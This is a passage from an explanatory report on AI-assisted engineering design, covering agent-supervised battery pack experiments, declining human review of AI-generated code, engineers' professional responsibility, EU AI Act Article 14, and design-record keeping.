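| Largest capacity | 135 Ah | 192.5 Ah | 187.5 Ah |
| Average number of attempts | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.4 |

The better designs kept the cells cool in a less obvious way, by splitting the current among more parallel strings of cells. The heat in each cell is I²R, where I is its current and R is its resistance, 0.05 ohms here. If 20 strings share the 48 amps, each cell carries 2.4 amps and produces 0.29 watts. With 40 strings, each cell carries 1.2 amps and produces 0.07 watts, and the pack has twice the capacity. Agents in the plain loop more often moved the cells apart, which also cools them but takes up room that more cells could have filled.

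The supervising agent did part of the job of a colleague who notices that a designer is stuck and suggests another approach. It didn't approve the designs. A numerical program determined whether each pack was valid, and people had written that program, the brief and the simplified physics. The supervisor ran on the same model as the designer, so the two could easily miss the same problems. The researchers measured the work required by counting attempts, which leaves out the extra model call that supervision adds to each one.

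The brief also left out weight and price. The most common supervised design had 8,100 cells, although 2,160 would meet the minimum capacity. At roughly 45 g per cell, the cells would weigh about 365 kg instead of 97 kg. Neither agent knew what the battery was for, so someone who does has to decide whether the extra capacity is worth the added weight.

### When designs outnumber the people who can review them

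The best evidence on review at high volume comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Over ten months, the average developer went from 21 proposed code changes a month to 44. The paper's more cautious estimate is that AI accounted for roughly a 1.5-fold increase.

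The company's volume of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. By a rough calculation, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

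Developers later reverted more changes, but not a larger share of them. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects don't lead to reverts and that they can't rule out hidden harm. Code that is hard to maintain, for example, may stay in place for years.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same trend across the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very productive people may account for most of it.

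Engineers who review physical products probably face the same time pressure. An engineer with 40 hours can spend four hours on each of ten designs, but only two on each of twenty. Automated checks can do some of the work, but an engineer may approve a board because it passed every rule, without looking for errors the checks missed, such as a misconnected reset pin.

The stable revert rate applies much less well to physical products. A programmer can undo a bad change in minutes, but a company can't undo a flaw in 5,000 brackets already on people's walls. A fatigue crack may also take years to appear, long after such a study would have ended, so a low rate of early returns would be weak evidence that the brackets were sound.

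One advantage of hardware is that most generated candidates are never built. A tool that proposes 2,000 brackets instead of 20 adds little to the final review if the company still makes only one. The review load grows with the number of different designs a company releases, and the company can limit that number. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review and tracking what people no longer check. An engineering firm could likewise decide how much review each part needs based on the consequences of failure, with a full review for every load-bearing part and spot checks for cable clips.

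### Who answers for the design

US licensing bodies put the responsibility on the engineer. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, adopted a position on AI in 2025. Under this position, licensed engineers keep "ultimate responsibility for decisions", must check AI outputs independently, and must not use AI to work outside their competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors reprints the position in full in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and recommends it to its licensees, but notes that Idaho has not adopted it as law.

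The statement lists ultimate responsibility and the ban on working outside one's competence under responsible charge, which generally means direct control and personal supervision of the work. An engineer who only receives a finished file and stamps it would struggle to meet that standard, whether the file came from a junior colleague or an AI agent. The ban matters particularly with agents, because an engineer who knows only how to design brackets can now ask for a pressure vessel and get a design that looks professional.

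Other bodies take a similar position. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, holds the licensed engineer responsible however a project uses AI. PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, supports the use of AI in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate use. Researchers who build autonomous systems largely agree. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) recommends treating each agent as an engineer in training, and rules out delegating the final signature because the signature carries personal liability. Yu and colleagues want the engineer who submits a design to remain accountable for it.

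The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) would extend the responsibility to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety, and would hold them to the same standards as a licensed engineer. A good argument for this is that the engineer who signs for a bracket can check its stresses, but has no practical way to find out whether a software update has made the generator worse at placing bolt holes.

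Licensing rules also leave out many designers. Many US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the person who approves a mass-produced shelf bracket may have no licence to lose. If the bracket breaks, an injured customer would normally claim against the manufacturer, and the company has to decide who had the authority to approve the design.

### When Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies

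Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. For a design tool, this would mean usable controls for rejecting and editing candidates, and accurate information about what the simulation leaves out.

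Most design tools probably fall outside the article because they aren't high-risk in the Act's sense. A system can become high-risk in two main ways:

- It is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.
- It has one of the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, or acting as a safety component in the operation of the electricity supply.

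A tool that proposes a bracket is not a component of the bracket, and a tool that lays out a circuit board for a power station does not operate the power station. However, AI that controls a machine's emergency stop could meet the first condition. So could software that designs implants for individual patients, if it counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment. The developer's stated purpose for the tool matters a great deal, so a general CAD program doesn't become high-risk just because one customer designs a dangerous machine with it.

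Companies also need to check when the EU AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Complying with the Act wouldn't show that a part is strong enough. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* that the Act is not an engineering standard, though it strengthens the expectation of human oversight where the consequences are serious.

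### Records that let someone reconstruct the decision

If the shelf bracket breaks after a year, the final CAD file will show its shape, but not why anyone chose that shape or what they knew at the time. In its statement, NCEES asks for clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. For a design tool with ratings, locks and overrides, a useful record would include the following.

| Event | What to record | What a reviewer could find out |
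|---|---|---|
| Setting up a run | Loads, constraints, objective, software version and random seed | Whether the tool solved the right problem |
| Showing candidates | Which designs appeared, in what order, with which figures and recommendations | Which alternatives the engineer could see |
| Rating | The designs compared, the choice, the person, the reason, and whether the tool used it | Whether taste or performance steered the search |
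| Locking | The part or property, hard or soft, who set it and why, and when anyone released it | Whether an old lock had ruled out a better design |
| Overriding | The design before and after, the reason, and the checks repeated afterwards | Whether anyone tested the edited version |
| Approval | The exact file, the results of each check, known gaps, and who signed | What the signer had evidence for |

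The order of events in a design's record matters as much as their content. For example, an engineer might thicken a bracket's neck by hand, lose that edit by correcting a load and rerunning the tool, and then approve the result without noticing. If the record showed only the final design, the engineer would seem to have chosen to accept a thin neck. With the full sequence, a reviewer could see that the edit had disappeared between two runs.

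Yu and colleagues' agent kept a record of this kind, including its solver input files and logs. When the classification society questioned a result, the team could trace it to the calculation that produced it, which they say helped them answer much faster. The agent also stored a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. A reviewer can compare hashes to confirm that the bracket in the simulation is the one that went to the factory.

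Repeating a run is harder than tracing it, because a language model may make different choices each time, even though the solvers give the same result for the same input. Yu and colleagues recommend fixing the software versions and running the agent several times with different random seeds. But a company that rents its model over the internet may lose access to the old version, so it should keep the model's outputs and the instructions that led to them.

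Reasons are the easiest part to lose, because a log of clicks doesn't contain them unless the engineer writes them down. Asking for a reason after every click would produce many entries that just read "looks wrong". It would be more practical to require reasons for locks, manual edits, failed checks that someone accepted, and the final choice, and to leave them optional for quick ratings.
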